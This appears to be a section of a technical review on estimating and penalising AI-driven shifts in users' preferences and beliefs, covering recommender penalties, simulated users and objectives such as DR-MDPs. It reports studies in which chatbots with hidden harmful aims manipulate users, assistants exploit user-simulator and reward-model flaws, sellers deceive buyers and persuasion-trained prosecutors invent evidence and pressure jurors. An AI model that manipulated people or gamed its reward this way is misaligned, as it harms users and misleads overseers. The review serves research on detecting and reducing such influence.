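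*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the recommender estimator by giving the simulated user an explicit hidden state. The state is a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs whose probabilities depend on one another. For example, believing that short videos reduce attention makes the simulated user more likely to believe that social media makes people stupid. At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims, the simulation adjusts the beliefs those claims affect, and a language model writes a reply based on the new state.

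They also collected human data that could reduce the need for a choice model. People talked to GPT-5, which argued against their view on a topic, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. Some people's beliefs barely changed, while others' changed a lot early on and then partly reverted. Averaging the two groups, or asking only at the end, would hide this pattern.

A language model judge gave conversations with the structured simulator 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 80 for conversations with real people and about 64 for ordinary language-model simulators. The structured simulator is the most promising replacement for the recommender's user model, but a simulator that converses like a human may not predict what a particular person would come to believe. The network also needs a separate map of beliefs for each topic, and it tracks belief in one statement over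 a few turns rather than preferences over months.

### Predicting real changes of belief

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested such predictions on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, and exchanged five to ten messages with it. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, a beneficial hidden aim or none, depending on the group, and its replies were either generic or adapted to a profile of the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that even high-risk investment is generally beneficial.

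The researchers first tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasiveness. Nearly all of the methods' scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved, and the best had a correlation of only 0.14. A reply can contain a manipulative tactic that fails, or change someone's mind without any tactic that a detector recognises.

They then gave four language models the finished conversation, the statement and the person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The table compares the predicted changes with the real ones. The error is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. A positive bias means the model tended to predict too high a final rating.

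| Model | Correlation with the real change | Error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | −0.1 |

The correlations show that a transcript contains information about how a person's belief will change, but the errors show that these models could use little of it. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have produced an error of about 22, and the models did only slightly better. Three of the four also had a systematic bias, and the biases differed in direction, so no single correction would fix them all. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores did not consistently help.

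Accuracy was highest when the chatbot had personal details and a harmful aim, with GPT-4o's correlation reaching 0.54. It was lowest when the chatbot had personal details and a beneficial aim, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34 across the four models. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious persuasion is easier to predict than subtle persuasion. If so, an estimator would perform worst on the influence that people are least likely to notice.

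The preference estimator's task is harder than the one these models had. The models were given a completed conversation and the person's exact starting point, whereas the estimator must infer the starting point and simulate the conversation. The models also predicted the total change in a rating, which includes changes that would have happened without the chatbot. A penalty requires the difference between how preferences move with the chatbot and how they would have moved without it, and only one of these can be observed.

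These early results come from models that companies have since replaced and that the researchers did not train for the task. Training on thousands of conversations with ratings before and after might improve the predictions considerably. The later ratings would still measure beliefs immediately after a conversation, and the experiments on political persuasion found that most of a change in belief can disappear within months.

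### Assistants that treat change as coming from outside

Developers have a more ordinary reason to track users' preferences, since an assistant should notice when someone's needs have changed. Research on detecting these changes could supply parts for an estimator, but it usually assumes that the assistant did not cause them.

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, test whether assistants can keep up with a user over six months of simulated conversation. Their users' preferences follow the rule

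uₜ = f(uₜ₋₁, ℓₜ),

where ℓₜ is a life event such as a new job. Unlike a slate in the recommender model, nothing the assistant writes can affect the user's preferences. The best of 25 leading models identified the user's current preference in 52.8% of questions, and all 25 were too inclined to choose a preference the user had outgrown.

Li and colleagues generated their conversations from known preferences because real conversations do not show when or why a preference changed, and the same conversation can fit several histories of the user's state. Carroll and colleagues had the same problem with clicks, since several beliefs can explain the same choices.

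To set a realistic rate of preference change, researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, asking them to rate preferences connected with a planned event before it happened and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six related ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Such data could help establish how quickly preferences change in ordinary life. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the event from chance variation in people's answers, or from anything else that happened in those two weeks, including conversations with an assistant.

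Other work makes the same assumption more simply. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of long-term assistants, writes preference changes into the user's history in advance. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor that can either explain directly or teach by asking questions. In one test, a simulated student's preferred style switches at a random turn, whatever the tutor has done, and the tutor does well if it adapts to the new preference. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) has a similar focus. It describes a method that learns the causes of preference shifts from data, but covers mainly causes other than the recommendations.

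This assumption is reasonable for testing whether an assistant can adapt, but it would make an estimator of influence useless. A user model trained only on such simulations would learn that every preference change comes from the user's life. It would then predict the same preferences with or without the assistant, so a penalty on the difference would be zero however much the assistant had changed the person.

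## Penalising departures from trusted preference changes

Even with a perfect estimate of how a policy changes people's preferences, a designer must still decide which changes to prevent. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues choose a few changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat large departures from them as potentially unwanted, rather than defining bad changes directly. A company could use the size of the departure to flag a policy for inspection before release, or subtract it from the reward when training a new policy. No list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method also penalises some harmless policies.

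### The distance and the objective

The calculation compares two versions of the same person. One has developed preferences uₜ under the policy in question. The other has preferences vₜ, which followed a safe shift instead. If xₜ is the item that the first version picked at step t, the distance is

D = Σ E[uₜ·xₜ − vₜ·xₜ],

where the sum runs over all steps and E is the average over the different ways the interaction could go. Both products value the same item. D is therefore large when people enjoy what they pick under the policy but would have seen little in it if their preferences had followed the safe shift.

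Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. One is no change, so vₜ always equals the initial preferences u₀. They call this very crude, since people change for many ordinary reasons. The other is the natural preference shift, which gives the preferences nₜ the same person would have developed with a random recommender. Ideally, the comparison would be with someone who could take in all the available content and fully control how their tastes developed. Random slates are a practical substitute that at least removes the policy's choices.

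The penalised objective starts with engagement and subtracts both distances, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Let P be the total value of the chosen items according to the person's present preferences, I their value according to the initial preferences, and N their value according to the natural ones. The two distances are then P − I and P − N, and the objective is

P − ν₁(P − I) − ν₂(P − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)P + ν₁I + ν₂N.

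If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to less than 1, dividing everything by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives

P + ν₁′I + ν₂′N,

with ν₁′ = ν₁ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) and ν₂′ = ν₂ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂). Carroll and colleagues use this form for training. The subtraction has turned into two extra scores for the same items.

Carroll and colleagues give the three scores equal weight (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3), so the objective is (P + I + N)/3. In effect, the recommender maximises the average rating that three versions of the user would give to everything the user picks: the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with random slates. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hedging their bets about how good or bad a preference shift is. Current systems in effect set that value at zero.

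The algebra also limits how strong the penalty can be. If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to 1, present enjoyment no longer counts, and if their sum exceeds 1, the recommender would gain by getting people to pick things they currently dislike. Anyone implementing the method should also check the sign of D, because the paper's pseudocode adds it to the training reward, although the derivation subtracts it. Adding it would reward the shifts that the penalty is supposed to discourage.

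### What the distance measures

An example with invented numbers shows how the penalty can change which policy scores highest. There are two kinds of item, and a user's preferences give the value of each. The user's preferences start at (0.6, 0.4), and random slates would have moved them to (0.5, 0.5).

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Item shown | Second kind | First kind |
| Preferences the policy induces | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.2) |
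| Value by present preferences | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Value by initial preferences | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Value by natural preferences | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Policy A scores higher on engagement, by 0.9 to 0.8, but policy B scores higher on the sum, by 1.9 to 1.8. Policy A replaced the user's taste with a different one, so its distance is 0.5 from the initial preferences and 0.4 from the natural ones, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 for policy B. Policy B also changed the user, by strengthening an existing taste, and a designer who worries about narrowing people's interests might not want it to have the higher sum.

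D compares the value of content, not the preferences themselves, although Carroll and colleagues call it a distance. Suppose that a third policy also induces (0.1, 0.9) but shows items of the first kind. These are worth 0.1 to the user now and would have been worth 0.6 at the start, so the distance from the initial preferences is −0.5. The user has changed as much as under policy A, but subtracting a negative number raises the policy's score. The policy still comes last, with a sum of 1.2, because it shows people things they no longer like, but D would fail as a warning of a preference shift. D would also fail to detect that someone had lost interest in gardening if the feed showed only cooking videos and the person liked those as much as before. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could easily substitute another measure, and one that compared uₜ and vₜ directly would detect both changes.

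### The cost in engagement

Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on the same simulated users as the estimator. To keep estimation errors out of the first test, they trained recommenders on those users directly and calculated all the scores from the true rule for how the users change. The table gives average totals over 1,000 runs.

| Value of chosen items | Myopic, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
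|---|---|---|---|---|
| By present preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement and the lowest sum. The items users ended up choosing had almost no value under their initial preferences and negative value under the preferences they would have developed with random slates. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 and kept users' preferences much closer to both safe shifts.

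Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but few companies would agree. The penalised policy even got less engagement than the unpenalised myopic recommender, so a company already using that recommender would lose about 8% of its engagement by switching. The penalised myopic recommender did better than the unpenalised one on all three measures, but Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary because it optimises the penalised objective only one step at a time.

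The last column also contains a negative distance. Users valued their items at 5.28 but would have valued them at 6.21 with their initial preferences, so D is −0.93. Their preferences had changed, but the recommender kept showing them items that suited their initial ones.

The sum favours the penalised policy, which was trained to maximise it. The result shows that a recommender can learn to satisfy all three evaluators at once and how much engagement it loses by doing so, but not that the evaluators' average measures what is good for a person. Carroll and colleagues also point out that they designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change preferences, which may not happen on every real platform.

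### Training against a mistaken user model

A company would not want to train an unsafe policy on real users, and it could not observe their preferences. The learned user model therefore has to simulate the user and calculate the penalty at each step of training. Carroll and colleagues repeated their experiment this way, then scored each policy twice, once with the user model's estimates and once with the true values.

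| Policy and what it trained on | Present, estimated / true | Initial, estimated / true | Natural, estimated / true | Sum, estimated / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, true users | 5.58 / 7.49 | 1.28 / −0.08 | 2.05 / −1.09 | 8.91 / 6.33 |
| No penalty, user model | 6.49 / 6.40 | −0.80 / −1.24 | 1.48 / −1.83 | 7.17 / 3.36 |
| Penalised, true users | 5.42 / 5.28 | 5.57 / 6.21 | 3.88 / 4.57 | 14.87 / 16.05 |
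| Penalised, user model | 5.78 / 5.48 | 4.94 / 5.61 | 4.41 / 4.43 | 15.15 / 15.52 |

The estimates correctly put the penalised policies well ahead, which is the main thing a company would need to know. But the user model gave the unpenalised policy trained against it a sum of 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36. Most of the difference, 3.31 out of 3.81, comes from the score by natural preferences. A company could never check this score, unlike the others, because it depends on the preferences the user would have developed if their history with the feed had been different.

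Training against the model cannot explain all of this error. The unpenalised policy trained on true users was not trained against the model, yet its score by natural preferences was too high by nearly as much. The model seems to estimate natural preferences badly for any policy that shifts users' preferences far from those the old policies produced.

The harm from training against the model is clearer in the scores by present preferences, which are all that an unpenalised policy is trained to maximise. When evaluated with the model, the policy trained against it scored 6.49, and the policy trained on true users scored 5.58. When evaluated on true users, the first policy scored 6.40 and the second 7.49. Training against the model had produced a policy that suited the model's mistakes and got about 15% less engagement than was achievable.

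This can happen even if a model's errors average out to zero. Suppose three policies are each truly worth 5 and the model scores them at 4, 5 and 6. Training selects the third policy because of the error in its favour. The more policies training can explore, the larger the favourable error it is likely to find. The logs also contain the least data to correct the model on unusual policies. The penalised policies were less affected, perhaps because they kept users closer to the natural shift, and the logs contained plenty of data on random slates.

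Recommender research still relies on such models. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders on a learned model of user engagement, which it describes as a useful but imperfect substitute for real rewards. The paper attributes 48% of the model's errors to choices that were inherently random or depended on circumstances missing from the data, so a better model trained on the same data would not remove those errors.

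In conversation, a simulated user's mistakes can build up over several turns. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) derives a limit on how far an assistant's real performance can differ from its simulated performance, based on the simulator's errors over the whole conversation. It also describes a simulated user that accepts an edit a real person would have sent back. This counts as a success for the assistant, which can learn to exploit the simulator's mistake.

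*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports this happening and calls it user-simulator hacking. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the assistant's training reward kept rising, but its performance with a different simulated user rose and then fell. When the replies varied more, training rewards were lower, but performance stayed stable or improved. This suggests that a preference model should sample simulated choices from its full predicted distribution, as Carroll and colleagues' model does, rather than always simulate the most likely choice.

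*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested trained assistants on 283 real people. An assistant trained with a language model playing the user earned higher simulated rewards, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time when the simulated user had first been trained on real people's messages. On an automated benchmark, the advantage of this more realistic simulator was greatest for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and disappeared for mathematics and coding. Conversations that might change someone's preferences are more like creative writing than mathematics or coding.

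Another error arises when designers describe simulated users by how their conversations ended. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that recommended two items equally often. The better item was bought by 80% of the people offered it, and the worse one by 20%. A simulator trained on these conversations, labelled "bought" or "left", will simulate half of all users buying. If a new assistant always recommends the better item, its real success rate is 80%, but the simulated rate stays at 50% because the labels partly reflect what the old assistant recommended. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing simulated users only by traits fixed before the conversation, or updating the user's state at each turn from what has happened so far.

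Carroll and colleagues' estimate of natural preferences may have a similar weakness, because it depends on initial preferences inferred from later choices. If a policy has already changed the user, the inferred preferences may include some of the new taste, and the policy's items will then seem to suit the original person better than they did. The errors for both unpenalised policies are in this direction, though the experiments do not isolate the cause.

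### The objective for a conversation

For an assistant, the chosen item xₜ becomes the reply yₜ, and the objective becomes

Σ E[r(yₜ, uₜ) + ν₁′r(yₜ, u₀) + ν₂′r(yₜ, nₜ)],

where r(y, u) is how much a person with preferences u would value reply y.

Developers can already compute the first term, r(yₜ, uₜ), at least roughly, because reward models and users' ratings estimate how much people like a reply. Even this term becomes unreliable if training relies on it for long enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing on a reward model's score alone. The score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The models did better when a language model periodically read the new replies and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward model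 seemed to score highly. This also worked in multi-turn conversations. A penalty on preference shifts might need similar updates, since an assistant could learn to influence users in ways its designers had not thought to measure.

Ratings from simulated users would add to the problem. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.1 overestimated people's overall ratings by 18% of the scale.

A developer could estimate the second term, r(yₜ, u₀), by building a model of someone's preferences soon after they start using the assistant, freezing it, and using it to score later replies. But the estimate would be inaccurate. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the reply that suits a particular user, no model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. The reward models trained for *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reached a correlation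 of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised replies.

These errors would tend to hide influence. A model that knows little about an individual falls back on what most people like, so the distance between its scores for the user's initial and present preferences would be close to zero even if the user had changed a great deal. The user may also have had no preferences about a topic when they signed up, for example if they first ask the assistant about meditation two years later.

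The third term, r(yₜ, nₜ), cannot be computed today. In the simulated feed, the random recommender showed the same even mix of content at every step, whatever the user did. Carroll and colleagues could therefore train a model to estimate natural preferences without simulating a second series of choices. An alternative assistant, however, would respond to what the user writes, and the user would write something different in return. A developer would have to simulate this second conversation from the beginning, with the errors that simulated users introduce. Comparing groups who use different assistants would give the average difference between the groups, but the objective needs nₜ for each person.

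Calculating the average E also requires simulated users, because it covers conversations that have not taken place. These users' preferences would have to respond to the assistant's replies as real people's do.

Developers do have a cruder penalty that needs no model of the user's preferences. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), a language model learns to write for a neural network that stands in for a human reader. To stop the language model from exploiting the stand-in's flaws, training subtracts

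β log [π(z | q) / π₀(z | q)],

where z is the text, q is the question, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to that text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the texts the model writes, this is a standard penalty in language-model training, known as the KL penalty. It discourages departures from trusted behaviour, where Carroll and colleagues' penalty discourages departures from trusted preference changes. It may limit new forms of influence, but it also holds back harmless improvements and does nothing about influence that the starting model already had.

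### Penalising false beliefs

The closest experiments in dialogue penalise changes in what a listener believes. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses four kinds of conversation. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The researchers know the truth about each of the house's five features, such as whether it is spacious. Language models play both parts, and a language model also estimates the buyer's beliefs after each message.

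Let φ be the list of true facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let bₜ be the probabilities that the buyer gives to those facts after the seller's t-th message. The measure, called belief misalignment, is

(1/n) (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖),

where n is the number of messages from the seller and ‖ ‖ adds up the sizes of the errors over all the facts. The result is positive if the buyer ends up further from the truth than at the start, and negative if the conversation has corrected the buyer's mistakes.

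Abdulhai and colleagues compared belief misalignment with an older measure called deceptive regret, which adds up how much the listener's beliefs change from one message to the next, whether or not the changes bring them closer to the truth. Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. A lie that raises this to 90% and an honest answer that lowers it to 10% both produce a regret of 0.4, while belief misalignment is +0.4 for the lie and −0.4 for the honest answer.

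Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, and regret at 0.74. The small difference suggests that the size of a change can be a fair warning sign when the speaker has a motive to mislead. It would be less useful with a tutor, who is supposed to change what people believe.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play the seller, penalising it for belief misalignment. The table compares this model with Llama's standard instruction-tuned version and with a model trained only on examples that passed a filter.

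| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained on filtered examples | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced misalignment by 78%. The average task reward fell by about a quarter, similar to the loss of engagement in the simulated feed, although Abdulhai and colleagues say there was no significant sacrifice in performance. Results varied widely between conversations. Filtering the examples achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement with almost no loss of reward. As with the preference penalty, a model simulated the person, so the experiment does not show whether real buyers would be better informed.

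This penalty is easier to define than one on preferences because nothing the seller says can change the facts about the house. Those facts also determine which changes are improvements, so the penalty can exempt honest corrections. Preferences have no such φ, so the designer has to compare them with another set of preferences, such as the person's earlier ones, which may be no better and may themselves result from someone else's influence. Like deceptive regret, a penalty on preferences therefore registers departures without distinguishing good from bad.

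Even for beliefs, the method works only if someone knows the relevant facts and has listed them. Many questions people ask an assistant, such as whether to change careers, have no settled answer. An assistant can also change what someone wants by saying only true things. If Alice's assistant eased her worries about junk food with accurate but carefully chosen facts, she could give up her plan without a penalty on false beliefs ever applying.

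### Penalising methods of persuasion

A designer can also penalise how a model influences people instead of what they end up believing or wanting. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) turns historical trials at London's Old Bailey into a game in which one language model, as prosecutor, tries to persuade another, as juror, to convict. Each case has a fixed set of evidence, so a judge model can identify invented claims.

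When training rewarded only the change in the juror's belief, the prosecutor became much more persuasive and less honest. A small Qwen model raised a sceptical juror's belief in conviction, initially 10%, by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Invented claims increased from about one per game to more than six. The behaviour also appeared in the house-viewing conversations, which the model had not trained on.

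Wei and colleagues then changed the reward to

μ₃ − μ₀ − 0.3k,

leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting. Here μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's belief before the first round and after the third, and k is how many of 11 unacceptable tactics the judge model found, such as inventing evidence, threatening or pressuring the juror. This reduced the number of such tactics per game by 55% to 72%, depending on the model and its earlier training. Persuasiveness still improved, but by only 26% to 49%.

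Coercive tactics declined more than distortions of the facts. One reason may be that the penalty counted each tactic once per game, so a second invented claim did not increase it. The same model served as both juror and judge, and some of the improvement may reflect tactics it failed to recognise.

Other remedies were less effective. Instructions about acceptable tactics and training on clean examples helped at first, but the effect faded once training rewarded only belief change. Wei and colleagues also taught the prosecutor to recognise invented claims almost perfectly, but it still used unacceptable tactics about as often as before.

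Penalising tactics suits preferences better than penalising false beliefs does, because people can agree that threats are unacceptable without agreeing on what someone should want. It also requires no estimate of how the person would otherwise have changed. But it misses influence that involves no objectionable tactic, such as months of friendly agreement in which each reply might look harmless on its own.

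### Penalties based on long-term measurements

Months of friendly agreement might still show up in measurements of the users themselves. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how people change as they use chatbots and feeding the results back into training. It draws on established questionnaires for qualities such as loneliness, dependence, values and well-being. The paper illustrates why time matters with a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In one conversation this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly conversations it may indicate a growing risk.

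Mitchell and colleagues suggest using such measurements either as constraints or as a number added to the reward during training. A constraint might forbid any version of an assistant that raises average loneliness by more than a set amount compared with a control group. With a number in the reward, training could instead favour a version that raises loneliness somewhat if its ratings are high enough to compensate. The researchers also call for preference data collected over longer periods, because people's goals change over months and current methods mostly assume that they stay the same. They have not yet trained a model in this way.

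For some of these measurements, the proposal can distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse, which a preference penalty cannot do. Most people would agree that becoming lonelier is bad, even if they disagree about whether someone should come to prefer poetry to politics. But a change in someone's answers to a questionnaire about values needs a standard of comparison, just as a change in preferences does.

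It is still hard to tell what caused a change, so an assistant could be penalised for loneliness that resulted from a user's divorce. Controlled trials avoid this problem by assigning people to assistants at random, but they usually last only weeks, and participants may behave differently because they know researchers are watching. Companies hold most of the longer records, which lack random assignment and contain private conversations that users may not have agreed to share for this purpose.

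Nobody can give every user a questionnaire after every conversation, so training would probably rely on a model that estimates the scores from what people write. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are often weak and apply only in particular contexts, and that someone who never mentions a feeling may still have it. Training would make this problem worse, because an assistant could lower its penalty by steering users away from talking about loneliness without making them less lonely.

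## Choosing what to compare a changed person with

A penalty on preference shifts compares the changed person with a baseline. The baseline could be the same person at an earlier time, or the person they would have become in other circumstances. The choice of baseline affects how much influence a system seems to have, and in conversation it can reverse the apparent direction of that influence.

### Why random slates are tolerable for a feed

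Random slates are a practical baseline because a company can show them to a few real users to check its estimates. Random selection can't lead users step by step towards particular tastes, but users can still choose among the items, so their tastes can continue to develop.

Random slates are not neutral, though, because they reflect the catalogue. A platform with mostly football videos would show mostly football. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, random slates moved most users towards one region of preferences without any policy steering them there.

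Carroll and colleagues (2024) list other baselines used in research on how social media algorithms amplify certain posts: a feed in reverse chronological order, a different recommender and no platform at all. They also had to choose a baseline in their own clickbait example, by labelling one of a recommender's two actions as doing nothing. They chose showing ordinary news because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it, and called this choice somewhat arbitrary.

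These baselines can give different results, but a company or researcher can implement each of them. A user who gets a random slate is still using the feed normally, unlike someone who asks an assistant a question and gets a random answer.

### What "no assistant" could mean

Suppose a woman with knee pain asks an assistant whether to have an operation. Her leaning is 60 on a scale from 0 (exercises) to 100 (operation). The assistant describes the risks of surgery and suggests trying exercises first, and her leaning falls to 40. The table uses invented numbers to show how much influence this reply has under different baselines.

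| Baseline | What happens instead | Her leaning | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier view | Nothing | 60 | −20 |
| A random reply | She ignores some irrelevant text | 60 | −20 |
| Silence | She waits, and the pain gets worse | 70 | −30 |
| A refusal | She asks her doctor, who suggests exercises | 42 | −2 |
| A search engine | She reads the websites of private clinics | 80 | −40 |
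| An earlier model | She gets a vaguer version of the same advice | 45 | −5 |
| A friend | She hears how well the friend's operation went | 85 | −45 |
| A physiotherapist | She gets firmer advice to exercise | 30 | +10 |

The assistant's reply is the same in every row. A penalty proportional to the size of the influence would be more than 20 times as large if the baseline were the friend rather than the refusal. Compared with the physiotherapist, the assistant pushed her towards the operation.

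A person's earlier view is the easiest baseline to measure. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) uses it to calculate a score from −100 to +100, which is positive when someone moves towards the AI's position. This works well for a single reply, because little else happens between the ratings before and after it. Over several months, using this baseline would mean attributing every change in the person's view to the assistant, whatever caused it.

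A random reply is the closest equivalent to a random slate, but it's a poor baseline. If the text is meaningless, the user ignores it or leaves. If it comes from someone else's conversation, it might recommend the operation. Sampling a reply from the assistant's own probabilities doesn't help either, because those probabilities are the policy whose influence the designer wants to measure.

Silence is closest to the formal idea of taking no action. But someone who gets no answer will usually look for one elsewhere, so the result depends on where they look. A refusal has the same problem, and it may also lead the person to conclude that their question was dangerous or that their condition is serious.

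A search engine is a realistic alternative to an assistant for many questions, but it also ranks what people see and may itself be influenced by AI. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe AI interfaces as becoming the main way people encounter information.

Users of an earlier model are the most practical comparison group for a developer, because the developer can assign people to the old and new versions at random. However, this comparison measures only the influence the new version adds. If each of five successive versions moves people 5 points further than the last, every comparison shows a small effect, but the total is 25 points.

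Comparison with another person depends heavily on who that person is. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest that the right baseline varies with the setting, and that for education it might be a human tutor. For a medical question, it might be a competent doctor. Professional standards give some guidance about what such a person would do, but there is no comparable guidance for a random reply.

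Choosing a baseline is difficult partly because it serves two purposes. To measure how much change an assistant caused, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it, which might be a visit to a misleading website. To judge whether the change was acceptable, it is often better to compare it with the effect of good advice, even if the person might never have received any. An assistant that gives the same advice as a good doctor to someone the website would have misled has a large effect, but may deserve no penalty. A single baseline cannot serve both purposes unless people would have received good advice anyway.

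### Rewards that depend on who is judging

Choosing a baseline would not settle which preferences a system should serve. To study that question separately, Carroll and colleagues assume in their 2024 paper that an inaction policy exists and that the designer knows how people change. They describe the situation as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world.
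- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person.
- A, the actions available to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- Rθ(s, a, s′), the value that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that action and its result.

A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning, has one reward function, whereas a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has one for each cognitive state, so the same event can have several values. The event need not be evaluated with the reward function of the state the person is in when it happens. For example, someone can judge today how they would want an assistant to treat them if they were drunk, addicted or deceived.

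In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions are:

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

If Bob judges each step by his preferences at the time, doing nothing for three steps scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he objects only at the first step. A system trained on this total would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The same three steps score −300 by natural Bob's standards and +300 by the standards of the man he becomes.

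Carroll and colleagues call this kind of problem normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The designer has to choose a rule that gives the whole course of events a single score. With that rule, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again, provided the state includes the history. Standard training methods can then solve it, but they cannot help choose the rule.

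The numbers are not enough to settle the choice either. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana dislikes nudges, while energised Diana wants them. The numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. One answer is to include in the model whatever makes the cases different, such as whether the system deceives anyone. Carroll and colleagues accept that this information is missing, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system that handles many kinds of situation.

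Defending the total of 100 by saying that Bob's later satisfaction outweighs his first objection assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person prefers inaction in both cognitive states, but values everything more highly in one of them. In that state, inaction is worth 25 and influence is worth 20. A system that maximises the running total keeps influencing the person to stay in that state, against the wishes of both versions.

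### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. In the table, R(θ, t) is the value that a person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. The person's state is θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end, and nₜ is the state they would have been in at step t under the inaction policy. The last column shows what each rule recommends for Bob over three steps if he starts in his natural state.

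| Objective | Formula to maximise | Intuition | Main failure | For Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards moving people into states that give high scores | Influence |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores the objections people had before the system changed them | Influence |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) | Ignoring later preferences removes the reason to change them | Holds people to old preferences, and may still change them | Do nothing |
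| Natural-shifts reward | Σ E[R(nₜ, t)] | People should be free to change as they would have anyway | Cannot aim for anything better than the natural course, and may still push people off it | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t), if the person's states evolve as they would under inaction | Without influence, present satisfaction is a safe guide | May leave inaction as the only option | Do nothing |
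| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change anyone | Allows influence that pays off at once | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t), for a chosen state θ* | Some states of mind are better guides than others | Someone has to choose θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single total (see below) | No version of the person should lose from the system's existence | Often permits only inaction | Do nothing |

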